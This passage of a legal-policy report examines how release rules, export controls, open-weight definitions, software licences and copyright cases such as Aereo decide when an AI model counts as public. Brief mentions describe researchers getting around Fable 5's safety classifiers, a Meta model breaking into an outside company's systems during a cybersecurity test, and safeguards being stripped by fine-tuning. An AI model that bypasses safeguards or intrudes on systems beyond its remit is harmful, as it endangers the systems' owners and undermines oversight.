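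*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest developers. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the final version kept the order's phrase "other trusted partners" or replaced it with wording closer to the press accounts.

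In a later one-page accord, signed with the White House on September 29, six AI companies promised internal controls to monitor models during training as well as deployment. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes the accord, which is also voluntary. Its commitments start before anyone outside the companies has access to a model.

### The restricted releases of 2026

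Developers restricted several releases in 2026, some at the government's request. The releases differ in when, or whether, the model became public.

Anthropic began in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing. Tom's Hardware reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic later expanded the programme, but a rule triggered by public release would not have applied however many partners joined. Under California's SB 53, the model counted as deployed when the first partner got access, unless the partners' main purpose was to evaluate it. That exception seems unlikely to apply, because the partners were given the model to find and fix flaws in software.

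The next release was harder to classify. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. If "model" means only the weights, Anthropic made the model behind Mythos 5 available to the public on June 9. If it means the weights together with the safeguards, Mythos 5 was still restricted. The first reading is good enough for a promise to preserve weights, but it would be a bad mistake for a duty to publish a safety report, because tests of Fable 5 with its safeguards on would reveal little about what Mythos 5 could do without them.

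Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both products, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both products for everyone. It disputed the order and later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

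The directive applied whether or not a product was public. It covered Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Giving a German engineer in Ohio access to a private instance would have broken the directive. DW reports that the ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

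The audience did matter when the government relaxed the controls. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls entirely. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes the department's letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of either model, "including deemed export". For a few days, then, chosen customers could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. That makes sense if officials trusted those customers more than the safeguards.

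In the same post, Anthropic promised to let the government test its most capable models "before broad release". That wording is closer to press accounts of the executive order than to the order's text. Read strictly, the promise would not have required Anthropic to show the government Mythos 5 before Glasswing partners received it, whereas the order's 30 days would have come before then. Anthropic may well intend to follow both the promise and the order.

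OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed the order's sequence more closely, before the framework existed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated June 26, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities ahead of the launch. At the government's request, it then started with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Section 3(b)(iii) describes choosing the partners together, which is more than sharing their names. OpenAI called the step temporary and argued that such a process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI's situation, which the company described as voluntary, with the order that Anthropic had no choice but to obey. Anthropic's products were offline at the time, so OpenAI may have found it hard to refuse a request from the same government.

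Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reports that the preview ended on July 9, when OpenAI made the models generally available. A duty that begins on public release would have started that day, 13 days later than one that begins with the first outside customer. OpenAI might have avoided the earlier date by relying on California's exception for evaluation. It had some basis for doing so, because it described the preview as partly a test of whether its safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of legitimate work. But it was offering a finished product through its API and its coding tool Codex, at a published price of $5 per million input tokens for Sol, the strongest version.

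OpenAI published a system card, its name for a safety report, on the first day of the preview and promised fuller test results once the models were broadly available. A developer would do this if it thought the preview counted as deployment, but a cautious developer would also do it if it wasn't sure. Anthropic's post about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't discuss deployment reports, so it isn't evidence either way about whether the company met the same duty for Mythos 5.

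Google followed a similar path in the autumn, after the framework was complete. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Google announced the model on October 28, gave it first to a group of cyber defenders and planned to add trusted partners gradually. Google also took part in the government's voluntary process for testing models before release, which could mean the August framework or the agreement with CAISI. It announced a price but no date for access by ordinary developers and consumers. They got access in November, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* lists the business and consumer products that included the model. GPT-5.6 and Carbon were thus each announced about two weeks before their wide release, and only selected customers could use them in the meantime.

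### Why Case B is the hard one

The table applies these rules to the four cases from the start of the report, assuming that the customers are in China (for the Measures), the developer has made a promise like Anthropic's, and the NSA would classify the model as covered.

| Case | China's Interim Measures | Promise to keep publicly released weights | The order's 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 vetted organisations, hosted | Probably outside, if only their staff use it | Only if the developer's staff also use the model heavily | Before the first trusted partner gets access |
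| B: a million customers, hosted, open to anyone | Covered | Covered | No clear start date unless partners come first |
| C: weights for 10,000 firms | Probably outside, if the developer selects the firms and only their staff use it | As in Case A | As in Case A, if the model still counts as closed-source |
| D: weights posted online | Doubtful, unless somebody also runs a service | Covered | Outside the framework, according to Axios' sources |

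Rules triggered by offering a model to the public differ most clearly from California's "third party" trigger in Case A, where they require nothing until one of the 40 organisations puts the model into a product for its own customers. Case C is similar, but a leak could also make the weights public without any decision by the developer. A promise about models that the developer has "publicly released" might not cover a theft.

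In Case D, the Chinese Measures may not cover the developer, even though anyone can download the model for free. Article 2 concerns services that provide content to the public, and a company that posts a file and runs nothing is arguably not providing such a service. Anyone who then builds a public chatbot on the file clearly is, and the phrase "or other means" in Article 22 might bring in the original developer as well. The American framework reportedly leaves out open models on purpose, so they escape a review that applies to models only a few partners can use.

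Case B is hard because "public" can describe either the offer, which anyone may accept, or the supply, which goes to one customer at a time. The rules mentioned here are better read as concerning the offer. Article 2 depends on whom a service is for, and a promise about "publicly released" models would mean very little if it left out every hosted chatbot on sale. On that reading, Case B is public from the day sign-ups open.

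The answer is less certain if the developer adds a condition that many people can meet. Suppose it accepts any registered business but no private individuals. China has tens of millions of companies, so such a service is about as open as most consumer products. But its customers are the kind of organisation whose own use Article 2 excludes, and the lawyers who expected case-by-case decisions in 2023 had little other guidance. An invitation system raises the same difficulty, because a developer can keep a selection process that no longer rejects anyone. It might start with Case A's 40 organisations, add 400 from a waiting list, then 40,000, and eventually approve every applicant within an hour.

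The 2026 releases avoided this problem because OpenAI and Google each announced when general access began. A "public release" trigger doesn't require such an announcement, so a developer could postpone its duties by still calling the product a "preview" while the waiting list cleared. The date when the first outside customer got access is easier to establish because the customer's account records it.

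## When model weights count as widely available

Under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, a customer who can only send requests to a model counts as much as one who holds its weights. Some other rules and proposals depend on whether copies of the weights have been distributed. The developer in Case B has given its million customers no copies, while the developer in Case C has given out 10,000. It is then hard to decide how many copies, or what way of distributing them, makes weights "widely available".

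### Ten thousand copies, a million, or open publication

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with "widely available" weights but did not define the phrase. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecoms and internet policy, handled the report. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a request for public comment from February 2024, stated that the term had no agreed meaning.

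In question 1(c) of its request, NTIA asked whether to define wide availability "by level of distribution", and suggested 10,000 entities, 1 million entities or open publication as possible thresholds. Case C exactly meets the lowest threshold. Case B meets none of them, because the question was about weights and Case B's customers don't have the weights. In question 1(d), NTIA asked whether access through web applications or APIs was more or less risky than a local copy.

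Counting holders makes some sense, because each one is another possible source of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 0.4% with 40 holders, 10% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000 and practically 100% with a million. Nobody knows the real rate, and firms that buy the same security software don't fail independently. But the chance rises smoothly with the number of holders, with no jump at 10,000 or anywhere else, so any threshold in a law would be chosen for convenience.

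NTIA received 362 comments on open model weights, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposed borrowing the definition of "widely available" from American tax law. Tax-exempt organisations must give copies of their returns to people who ask, unless the returns are already widely available. To meet that definition, an organisation must announce the document, explain how to download it, use a format that reproduces the original exactly, and let anyone have it without a fee or special hardware or software. Castro told NTIA not to base its definition on the number of downloads or the number of places offering them. He would count "gated" models, for which users must request permission, as widely available if approval is automatic.

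The tax test fits its original purpose well, since a charity has no need to post copies to people who can download them, but it fits weights less well. A developer that sold its weights to anybody for $100 would fail the test, although the fee would stop hardly anyone with bad intentions. The hardware condition is also awkward, because anyone with a large disk can store Llama 3.1 405B but running it takes about $200,000 of chips. Castro's simpler version, weights "freely accessible on the Internet", has no hardware condition but would still exclude weights sold for a small fee.

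*Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, describes seven levels of openness, from fully closed models to weights, data and code released without restrictions. It recommends treating a model's level of openness as one factor in judging its risks. That may be sensible advice for a regulator examining one model, but because it sets no numerical threshold, it would not help a developer that wants to know in advance whether its 10,000th copy changes its duties.

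Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) compared publishing only the weights to giving away a compiled program as freeware in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a consumer advocacy group's reply. Users can run the program, but they lack what they would need to see how it was made. They also wanted developers of closed systems to accept extra responsibilities and oversight, because such developers avoid public scrutiny. On this view, Case A deserves closer supervision than Case D, the opposite of what a threshold based on the number of copies would produce.

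In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, written for the Abundance Institute, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) accepted, for descriptive purposes, that a model is open if its developer has posted the weights in at least one freely accessible repository. They thought the label should have little or no legal effect, because the risk depends mainly on what people do with a model. They also argued that publishing weights is speech under the First Amendment, by analogy with a 1996 ruling that protected encryption code. If they are right, it would probably be harder for the government to restrict Case D than Case C.

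None of the four groups proposed a number. All four favored open models, so they had little reason to help define where restrictions might begin.

NTIA's final report, in July 2024, also set no number. It defined widely available weights as those released openly to the public, by download or other mechanisms. Case D fits this definition. Case C does not, however many firms sign, because the developer releases the weights only to those firms. Trade-secret law similarly lets information stay secret when its owner shares copies under contract. The definition is less clear for a gated download that approves everyone, and for stolen weights, since a thief's upload may not count as a "release". NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict the weights for now.

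### American policy since then

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so NTIA's definition is now mostly of historical interest. Whether weights are open or closed still matters under the government's testing framework. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open models made by American companies, and MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the exemption seemed to cover Chinese ones too. Because the framework is unpublished, a developer in Case C could not look up whether 10,000 contracted copies made its model open.

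MacCarthy objects to the exemption itself. Meta sold access to its closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He thinks the plan to publish is no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 should face. Supporters of the exemption answer that such testing is pointless because anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. But a developer that hosts a closed model can watch a customer's fine-tuning and stop it, which weakens his reply.

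Other recent documents contain little about how widely weights circulate. The White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 lists 12 subfields of AI and autonomy, but *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages, although the strategy describes its lists as incomplete. In November, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted those models. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committee chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal systems. Both ideas depend on where a model comes from, not on how many people have it.

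### The EU exemption for open-source models

Publishing weights can also reduce a developer's duties. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act exempt some providers whose models have a free and open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are "made publicly available". These providers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the Union. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because an open licence reveals little about either. The exemptions give developers a reason to argue that their weights are public, the opposite of their incentive under most release rules.

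The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make that argument difficult for Case C. They require that access be free of charge and open to anyone interested, and that everyone who gets the model be free to pass it on. Case C fails because the developer bans redistribution, no matter how many firms get the model. It would also fail if the developer selected the firms or charged them.

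Case D qualifies only if the licence is permissive enough. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires large users to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licences are an example of the second type, with a limit of 700 million monthly users. That limit counts the users of a licensee's products, not the holders of the weights. So weights that anyone can download, and that NTIA would have considered widely available, may still not qualify for the exemption.

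The Commission allows some control over downloads. A developer may verify users for safety or security, and could do so with an automatic identity check, provided that it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, based on objective criteria. But if it collects users' personal data for anything except security, such as marketing, the Commission treats that as a form of payment, and the developer loses the exemption.

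Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption. SB 53's computing threshold is ten times the level at which the Act presumes such risk, so a model large enough for SB 53 would not normally qualify in any of the four cases.

### "Published" technology in export control

The US Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most "published" technology and software. Section 734.7 counts them as published when they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting them on a public website is enough. So is selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one, whereas charging a price would rule out meeting the tax test or the EU exemption.

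In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this idea to weights. Its AI diffusion rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that the category did not cover weights that a developer had published. BIS said that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

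Under this rule, a developer in Case C could have needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign firm, because its contract restricts further dissemination. It could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including that firm, without a licence. This result is defensible, though it looks odd. Published weights benefit researchers and small companies in ways that a private sale doesn't, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. Few developers would publish their most valuable asset just to avoid applying for a licence.

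BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it through an interim rule in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the interim rule took effect on November 19 and removed category 4E091. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that this largely formalized the existing position. The definition of "published" remains, and it still matters because BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Such a letter could cover the weights in Case C but should not cover those in Case D, since published technology is outside the regulations. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

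### Copies and network use in software licences

Open-source licences have long distinguished between giving someone a copy of a program and letting them use it. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the Free Software Foundation published in 2007, attaches its main conditions to "conveying" a program, meaning any distribution that lets other people make or receive copies. Someone who conveys a modified GPL program must license it under the GPL and supply the source code. Letting people use the program over a network without sending them a copy does not count as conveying.

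Programmers called this gap the "application service provider loophole". A company could improve a GPL program, run it as a website for millions of people and keep its improvements secret. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) is nearly identical to the GPL, but its section 13 closes the gap by requiring anyone who modifies an AGPL program to offer the modified source code, free, to all users who interact with it remotely over a network.

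These licences bind people who build on someone else's work, not the original author. Suppose the developer in Case C made its model by fine-tuning weights that another laboratory had licensed under the GPL. Giving a copy to the first firm would already count as "conveying" under the GPL, so that firm would be entitled to the source, though the general public would not. The GPL also forbids further restrictions on recipients, so the developer could not ban the firm from passing the model on. Any of the 10,000 firms could then legally post the weights, turning Case C into Case D without a leak. In Case D, the upload is conveying, and the developer must make the source available with it.

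It is unclear what counts as a model's "source". The GPL defines source as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning its weights, which suggests that the weights are the source. Garcia and colleagues' comparison with freeware suggests instead that weights are like a compiled program and the source is the training code and data. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, and if it doesn't, a copyright licence has little force over them. Most developers avoid the problem by choosing other licences. Chilson and Whitehair mention that Mistral, a French developer, released its models under Apache 2.0, which does not require anyone to share their modifications.

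### Why hosted models mostly fall outside

The table shows whether each case meets each test. For the licences, it assumes the developer built its model by modifying someone else's GPL or AGPL work.

| Test | Case C: 10,000 copies under contract | Case D: weights posted online | Cases A and B: hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's 2024 definition of widely available | No | Yes | No |
| EU open-source exemption | No | Yes, with a free licence and no systemic risk | No |
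| "Published" in US export control | No | Yes | Probably not |
| GPL duty to share source | Yes, from the first copy | Yes | No |
| AGPL duty to share source | Yes, from the first copy | Yes | Yes |

Case B does not meet NTIA's definition, because the public can use the model but cannot get its weights. It also clearly fails the EU test. The Commission treats a model as monetised if its provider hosts it exclusively on its own platform and either charges for access or shows advertisements to people who use it for free. Even a free chatbot without advertisements would fail, because its weights are not publicly available.

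A cloud company that runs a model for its developer receives a copy. The GPL expressly lets a developer give a copy to a company that only provides facilities for running it, without having to share the developer's own additions. The company must act exclusively on the developer's behalf and under the developer's control. An ordinary rented server fits that description. Amazon's Bedrock fits less well, because AWS offers the model to its own customers. SB 53 has no comparable clause.

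The AGPL differs from the other tests because its duty to provide source covers remote users, including those on a private instance. In Case A the developer would have to offer the source to the people using the model at the 40 organisations, and in Case B to a million customers. If the weights count as source, any of those customers could ask for them and post them online. If the developer fine-tuned a separate version for one law firm, only the firm's staff could claim that version's source, because only they interact with it.

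Export control is harder, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated hosted access as requiring a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority. An export inside the United States requires a "release" of technology to a foreign person, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release, because it reveals none of the underlying technology. Claude Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights or code. An article in Lawfare agrees that remote use is not clearly an export, though it suggests that some individual outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology.

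The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another. If a rival laboratory can extract much of a model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions, access begins to look like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to compiled software. People can reconstruct source code from a compiled program with much effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company sued over the directive on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

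The same essay calls section 734.7 a "plausible out" for Anthropic, arguing that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with its argument about release. If using Fable 5 reveals nothing of the technology, the public has not received the technology, and Anthropic has published nothing. The two arguments work better as alternatives. Either hosted access is not a release, or it is, and a developer that sells access to everyone has released the model to everyone. The second alternative would help Case B but not Case A, where the developer chooses the customers. Even in Case B, the condition about further dissemination remains an obstacle, since customers cannot pass on a model they don't hold.

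The November 2026 rule weakens the assumption that export controls require a transfer to the user. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, even though the chips never reach those companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this with earlier BIS guidance, which said the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider sent the user nothing. The firm also notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

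The rule concerns chips, not models, and does not define "remote access", so whether it covers a private instance could depend on how the instance is provided. A Chinese company that reserves a block of GPUs for its own instance looks much more like a customer renting chips than a company that pays per token for a model's output on shared servers, although neither holds a copy of the weights.

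## Individually assigned copies in copyright law

Courts have already had to decide whether assigning each customer separate equipment and a separate copy makes a service private. The American cases are about television, and they arose because US copyright law gives a programme's owner control over public performances but not private ones. A company that could show it had given a million private performances of a programme would not need the owner's permission.

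### Performing a work "to the public"

The Copyright Act of 1976 gives the owner of a film, play, song or television programme the exclusive right to perform it publicly. A performance is public if it happens in a place open to the public, or wherever a substantial number of people outside a normal circle of family and friends has gathered. It is also public if somebody transmits it to the public "by means of any device or process". Under this second part of the definition, called the Transmit Clause, it makes no difference whether the people "capable of receiving the performance" receive it in the same place or at the same time.

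Congress wrote the clause largely because of cable television, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014). In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that cable companies, which picked up broadcasts with well-placed antennas and sent them to subscribers by wire, only helped viewers receive the programmes and did not perform them. Congress rejected both decisions in the 1976 Act, which treats cable companies as performers and sets the terms and fees on which they may carry broadcasts.

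The clause is harder to apply when a company sends a film to a million people one at a time, using a separate copy for each. "Capable of receiving the performance" could refer to the one recipient of each transmission or to all million viewers of the film. In Redd Horne (1984), a federal appeals court decided an easier case. Customers at a video shop chose a film to watch in a private booth, and an employee played the cassette on a machine wired to the booth's television. The court found a public performance because the shop played the same cassette repeatedly to different members of the public.

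### Cablevision's one-subscriber rule

The harder version came up when the cable company Cablevision wanted to offer subscribers a video recorder kept in its own building instead of their homes. Walker (2008) wrote the opinion in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Lawyers usually call the case Cablevision.

Cablevision split its stream of programmes in two. One stream went to customers live, as before. The other went to a server that checked whether any customer had asked to record the programme and saved a separate copy for each one who had, on a part of a hard drive reserved for that customer. If 10,000 customers recorded the Super Bowl, Cablevision made 10,000 recordings, and each customer could play only their own. Owners of films and programmes sued. A trial judge held that playing a recording back to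 the customer was a public performance, but the appeals court reversed.

The appeals court reasoned that transmitting a performance is itself a performance, so whether it is public depends on who can receive that particular transmission. Only one subscriber could receive each playback. The court rejected two wider readings. The first counted the programme's whole potential audience, but anybody might watch any programme, so every transmission would be public and the words "to the public" would have no effect. The second counted everyone who could receive the original broadcast. On that reading, a person who recorded a show and sent it to a television in the next room would be performing publicly, just because a network had once broadcast it.

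The court made one exception, which let it reconcile its reasoning with *Redd Horne*. The Second Circuit's 2013 decision in *WNET v. Aereo, Inc.* summarises the resulting rule. Courts should not add private transmissions together unless they all come from the same copy of the work. If they do, and the public can view that copy, the transmissions are public performances. If Cablevision had saved one master recording and played it to 10,000 customers, it would probably have lost. The *Aereo* judges thought this was probably why it made 10,000 recordings when sharing one would have been more efficient.

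The 2008 opinion warned that its ruling did not generally let companies avoid copyright liability by giving each subscriber a separate copy of every work. Aereo soon tested that limit.

### Aereo's antennas

For a monthly fee, Aereo let subscribers in New York City watch and record local broadcast channels over the internet. It had no licence from the programmes' owners. Its building in Brooklyn held thousands of dime-sized antennas. When a subscriber chose a programme, a server assigned her one antenna and tuned it to the right channel. Other equipment turned the signal into data and saved it in a folder reserved for her. After six or seven seconds, Aereo began streaming the programme to her from that copy. It deleted the copy when the programme finished playing unless she had pressed "Record". If a thousand subscribers watched the same match, Aereo used a thousand antennas and made a thousand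 recordings.

Television networks asked for an order to stop Aereo from streaming programmes while they were still on air. The trial judge refused, and in April 2013 the Second Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one. It did so because Aereo's system, like Cablevision's, made a unique copy for each customer and played the programme back only from that copy.

The networks argued that the court should at least count together all the streams of a programme that one company sends. The majority replied that counting this way would have made Cablevision's recorder illegal. The networks also complained that Aereo had designed its system around the Cablevision decision. The majority saw this as a reason to think the earlier decision was wrong, not a reason to distinguish it, and one panel of the court cannot overrule another. The judges accepted that courts should perhaps care more about what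 a system does than how its engineers built it, but said their precedents "held that technical architecture matters".

Judge Denny Chin dissented. He called Aereo's system a sham, with "no technologically sound reason" to use thousands of tiny antennas in place of one big one. He wrote that, on Aereo's theory, the company could stream the Super Bowl live to 50,000 subscribers and call each stream private. He also distinguished Aereo from Cablevision, which already paid to carry the programmes its customers recorded and offered its recorder as an extra. Aereo paid nothing and needed the copies to have a service at all. Aereo also declined to offer New Jersey channels that its antennas could pick up, which Chin took as a sign that it feared being sued outside the Second Circuit. A court in California had already refused to follow the Cablevision decision and stopped a similar service.

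Chin's own definition of "public" would have covered a transmission to anyone except oneself or an intimate relation, however few people could receive it. This is close to the phrase "a third party" in California's SB 53. Under Chin's definition, even a paid private instance for one stranger would be public.

### How the Supreme Court answered Aereo

In June 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion went through Aereo's argument in stages.

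Aereo first argued that it did not perform anything. It said that it supplied equipment, like a shop that sells antennas and video recorders, and that the subscriber performed the programme by pressing a button. The majority rejected this argument based on the history of the Act. Congress had changed the law to cover the old cable companies, and Aereo, much like them, used its own equipment, outside its customers' homes, to carry broadcasts to them almost as they aired. Unlike a cable system, Aereo's did nothing until a subscriber clicked. The majority thought this made no difference to the subscriber or the broadcaster, since cable subscribers had also chosen what to watch by turning a knob.

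Aereo then argued that it transmitted a new performance, created when it streamed the programme to a subscriber, rather than the network's original broadcast. The networks disagreed, but the majority accepted Aereo's view for the sake of argument because it thought Aereo would lose anyway.

Aereo's argument most relevant to private instances was that each stream was a private performance because only one subscriber could receive it. Nobody disputed the fact, but the majority rejected the conclusion because a company can transmit one performance through many separate transmissions. Breyer compared this to sending a message to friends, which a person can do with one email to all of them or an identical email to each. He also relied on the wording of the Transmit Clause, under which people can receive a performance "at different times". That would be impossible if a performance always meant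 a single act of sending.

The personal copies didn't help Aereo either. The clause covers sending a programme by any device or process, including from a thousand separate recordings. Aereo showed the same images and played the same sounds whether it used one copy or a thousand.

The remaining question was whether Aereo's subscribers were "the public". The majority held that they were, because they were a large number of people, unrelated and unknown to each other. It also considered their relationship to the programmes. A car dealer provides cars to the public, but a valet returning cars to their drivers does not, because the drivers already own them. Aereo's subscribers had no prior claim to the programmes, so they were more like the dealer's customers.

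The majority based its reasoning on what Congress wanted. It considered Aereo's antennas and copies "behind-the-scenes" details that did not change the company's commercial aim or significantly change what subscribers saw. If these details made the service private, any cable company could install similar equipment and stop paying copyright owners. Unlike Chin, the majority did not need to find that the system was a sham, so Aereo would have lost even with an excellent engineering reason for using small antennas.

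### Scalia's dissent and the limits of the decision

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought that Aereo did not perform the networks' programs, so he did not consider whether a performance was public. In his view, a company infringes directly only if it chooses the copyrighted material, as a video-on-demand service does when it assembles a catalogue. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, because the customers decide what to copy. Scalia shared the majority's feeling that the law ought not to allow Aereo's service, and noted that the networks had other claims pending, but he thought closing loopholes was a job for Congress.

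Scalia also attacked the majority for deciding by resemblance to cable television without explaining how much resemblance was enough. If the ruling depended on the television being live, he pointed out, Aereo could carry on by making its subscribers wait until each programme had finished. And if a company performs because it looks like a cable company, it must also perform publicly for the same reason, which would make the majority's discussion of "the public" unnecessary. If Scalia is right, the majority's email and valet examples did not affect the result, and the case offers little guidance on services that don't look like cable.

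The majority called its holding limited. It said that a user's choice of content might matter more with other kinds of provider, and that it had not considered services whose customers pay mainly for something other than the transmission of copyrighted works, such as remote storage. It left cloud computing and remote video recorders for later cases. Cablevision's result may therefore still stand, since its customers had already paid for the programmes they recorded. Cablevision's reasoning is much harder to defend, because the Supreme Court refused to treat a stream as private merely because only one person could receive it.

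### Communication to the public in the EU

European law reached a similar result more easily. The EU's copyright directive of 2001 gives authors control over "communication to the public", including making a work available so that people can get it "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". Other rightholders have a parallel right containing the same phrase, which Szpunar (2026) quotes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. A service that sends each customer a separate stream on request is therefore the typical case under this part of the directive.

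The directive does not define "public", but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted it as an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients, which excludes groups that are too small. In SCF (2012), the court held that a dentist who played music in his practice was not communicating it to the public, partly because so few patients were there at once.

ITV Broadcasting v TVCatchup (2013) is the closest European counterpart to Aereo. TVCatchup streamed British television over the internet through a separate connection for each viewer. The Court of Justice held that these connections were irrelevant because they did not prevent a large number of people from having access to the same work at the same time. The judgment came less than a month before the Second Circuit ruled in favour of Aereo.

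Recipients need not all have access at the same time. In Tom Kabinet (2019), a Dutch company ran a "reading club" that sold second-hand e-books to its members. The court counted the people who could get the same book in succession as well as those who could get it at once, and concluded that the number was substantial. It relied on two facts: anyone interested could join, and the site did nothing to ensure that only one member at a time could use a copy. The first fact also holds for Case B. The second leaves a slight possibility of a different result for a service that does limit each copy to one person at a time, but a hosted model that a million people can use at once would hardly meet that condition.

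Two cases about online recorders show how little European law depends on who has which copy. VCAST used its own antennas to record the Italian television programmes its customers chose, and saved a separate copy for each customer in cloud storage. It relied on an exception that lets people make copies for private use. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the exception did not cover the service, because VCAST was also giving people access to the programmes, and its customers taken together were a public. In Ocilion (2023), an Austrian company's system saved a single master copy of each programme and let every customer who had asked to record it play that copy. The Court held that the exception did not cover this service either. Cablevision's rule would have favoured VCAST's separate copies over Ocilion's shared master copy.

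Ocilion won on another point, about suppliers. It sold its system to businesses such as network operators, which offered it to their own customers. The court held that supplying a business with the necessary hardware, software and technical help was not itself a communication to the public, even if the supplier knew that people might use the system to watch programmes without permission. By analogy, a developer that gives a firm in Case C a copy of the weights would not be offering the model to the public just because the firm uses them to build a public chatbot. China's definition of a provider, which mentions supply through a programmable interface, suggests the opposite for a developer that runs the model itself.

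### Gemini's answers as communication to the public

In a case now before the Court of Justice, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers that its chatbot Gemini gave using the publisher's news articles. The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) lists communication to the public among the questions the Hungarian court referred. According to Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), the publisher's example was a request to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article did not mention.

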